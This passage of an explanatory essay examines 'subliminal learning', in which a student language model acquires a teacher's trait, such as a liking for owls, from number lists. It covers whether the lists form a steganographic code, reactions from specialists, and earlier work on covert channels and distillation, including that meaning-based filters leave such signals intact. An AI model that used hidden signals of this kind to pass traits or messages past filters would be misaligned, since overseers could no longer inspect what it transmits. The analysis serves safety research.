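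Even if a copy could read the list in a single run, that alone wouldn't make it a message. A third commenter proposed using trait transfer as a kind of paternity test. If one company's model picks up traits from numbers written by another company's model, its developer may have built it from the other model's weights. Only a related model would respond to the numbers, so they would reveal the relationship without the model that wrote them having sent a message. The list would be a message only if the model had written it differently because a copy was going to read it. The woman who tips over her medicine bottle for her later self meets this condition, but the owl teacher doesn't.

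#### A signal that no existing model can read

Finally, suppose a company deletes the base model and every copy of it, but keeps the owl lists. Every remaining model would then have a steganographic gap of zero, since none would gain anything from the lists. But the lists would be unchanged, and their digits would still depend on the teacher's preference.

Whether the owl lists are still in a code depends on what it means for a receiver to be able to invert a mapping. It makes more sense to require a possible receiver than one that exists now. Otherwise, an ancient script would have stopped being a code when its last reader died, and become one again when somebody deciphered it. But if no procedure could distinguish the owl lists from control lists, even with unlimited data and computing power, then no receiver is possible, because the two have the same distribution and there is no information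 to read.

A signal that no existing model can read falls between these two cases, because it contains information that a later reader might recover. Testing a dataset on every available model can show only that none of those models picks up a trait from it.

### Whether the finding was already known

Specialists disagreed about how surprising the result was. Thezvi wrote, "I would not have predicted that this would work at this scale", but quickly guessed the explanation, that each weight serves many purposes, so a change that produces a liking for owls also changes much else. Thezvi called the result important but narrow. A commenter on Hacker News found it "not that surprising", and another attributed it to the overlap between unrelated concepts inside a model, which differs between models with different starting weights. That explanation is good, but the commenter gave it after reading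 the result. When the study appeared in Nature in 2026, Hollinsworth, an outside researcher, told Live Science that it was another reminder of how little developers understand about training powerful models safely.

Others said outright that the finding was old. On Hacker News, a user called pyman accused Anthropic of repackaging distillation work by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Other users replied that Anthropic hadn't claimed to have invented distillation, and that it was much older than either company's work. Hinton and colleagues had named it in 2015. One of the users wrote that the surprising part was that a student could pick up behaviour not obviously present in the teacher's text.

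Willison (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, used Hinton and colleagues' term "dark knowledge" for the owl preference. The two are related, but the number lists contain no probabilities for animals. One of Schneier's readers pointed to an earlier parallel, "Ananke", a 1971 story by Stanisław Lem in which a man's obsessive character passes to the spaceship computers he trains.

A stronger argument for priority divides the finding into five claims:

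1. Outputs reveal more than their topic.
2. Irrelevant inputs can teach.
3. Students inherit properties that nobody meant to pass on.
4. Sampled text is enough, without the teacher's probabilities.
5. Filtering by meaning doesn't remove the signal.

If each of these had support before 2025, and together they amount to the finding, then the finding was already known.

#### Outputs reveal more than their topic

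This claim has the longest history. Lampson pointed out in 1973 that a program could reliably transmit data through any effect it had on the system, however small. The earliest clear case in neural networks is the key-exchange scheme of 2002.

Clive Robinson, one of Schneier's readers, used the general principle to argue that earlier work had anticipated the result. He said Claude Shannon had shown that a channel needs redundancy to carry information, and Simmons had shown that redundancy always creates room for further channels inside the first. In the digital signature schemes Simmons examined, a signed message is about three times as long as its text. One third carries the text, another proves who sent it, and the last is normally wasted, so it can carry a secret message as long as the text. Robinson concluded that a student would find any bias in a teacher's output, however small, and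 that the result was "very much expected".

The argument shows that number lists have room for a signal about owls, but not that a preference for owls will affect the numbers or that a student that learns the numbers will acquire the preference. It also predicts transfer that didn't occur. If a student absorbed every bias in its data as a trait, the Qwen-based student would have picked up the trait from GPT-4.1 nano's data, and Qwen students would like dolphins. Robinson also compared the effect to the pendulum clocks that Christiaan Huygens saw fall into step in 1665. The comparison suits the 2002 networks better, because those two networks adjust to each other, whereas the teacher never responds to the student.

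#### Irrelevant inputs can teach

The earliest support for this claim on a real task came in 2018, when Orekondy and colleagues used everyday photographs to copy an eye-disease classifier. Experiments with random words and random pixels followed in 2019. Brockers and colleagues mention a related method, data-free distillation, which makes artificial inputs more relevant by optimising them to resemble the teacher's training data.

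The Language Log post notes a resemblance to a fashion, about ten years earlier, for retraining image classifiers with noise to make them do silly things. The best-known tricks of that period changed the image, not the classifier's weights, so they are more like adversarial examples than distillation.

In all the earlier distillation experiments that involved a task, the student still received the outputs relevant to that task. The 2025 digit experiment seems to have been the first to withhold them.

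#### Students inherit unintended properties

In 2022, Ojha and colleagues tested directly whether students pick up a teacher's weaknesses and biases, and found that they pick up some of them. Goldblum and colleagues had partly anticipated this result in 2019, when they found that students trained only on unaltered photographs acquired resistance to attacks. In both studies, the students learned from the teacher's answers to the same kind of question they were later tested on.

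Model collapse, in which models deteriorate as they train on the output of earlier models, is another unwanted effect of machine-made data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out two differences between collapse and subliminal learning. Collapse develops over many rounds of training, while subliminal learning takes one. And in subliminal learning, the student acquires a particular trait that the teacher got from an outside source.

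#### Sampled text is enough

The 2002 networks exchanged only single bits. In 2019, Wallace's student network learned to read digits using only another network's labels for clothing. The earliest support involving text from a language model is from 2024, when Sander and colleagues showed that a student model could pick up a watermark from ordinary-looking passages.

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* suggests why a student can learn from samples of a teacher's output instead of its probabilities. It reports that a student can recover class labels from enough randomly sampled answers, and proposes that 30,000 number lists leak the teacher's logits in the same way. With 30,000 draws from one distribution, for example, a student could estimate a probability of 10 per cent to within about 0.2 percentage points. A language model has a harder task because each list creates a different context.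 The student rarely gets two draws from the same distribution, so it has to combine evidence from different contexts.

#### Filtering by meaning leaves the signal in place

Simmons established a version of this in 1983, though for a channel designed to survive inspection. The host country can approve every word of a report and still miss the secret bit. Sander and colleagues' watermarked text also read normally, so a filter for meaning would probably have left the watermark intact, but they didn't test one. Nobody seems to have run such a test before 2025 for a trait that no one had encoded in the data.

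#### What the five claims leave out

The first four claims therefore had support, though sometimes in a weaker form, and the fifth had support only for signals that someone had planted. Even if all five had been firmly established, they would not have implied that a trait can pass through outputs that cannot openly express it, or that the transfer usually fails when the student has a different base model. Someone who knew only the five claims might well have expected Qwen to learn the trait from GPT-4.1 nano's data.

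Earlier work had hinted that a shared starting point mattered. Krishna and colleagues had seen a slight benefit from using matching versions of BERT, though model size could also explain it. Nakkiran's photographs showed that a pattern can depend on one network's weights, but other networks learned nothing useful from those photographs. The controlled comparison of starting weights and the proof of why they matter for one small training step appear to have been new in 2025.

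The researcher Samuel Marks summed up the result as "You can learn physics by watching Einstein do yoga", which became the title of the Language Log post. Thezvi corrected this, saying that watching Einstein do yoga teaches you something about how to be Einstein, which might then help with the physics. The correction captures a point the older work had missed, that the lesson is of little use to a student who isn't already very like Einstein.
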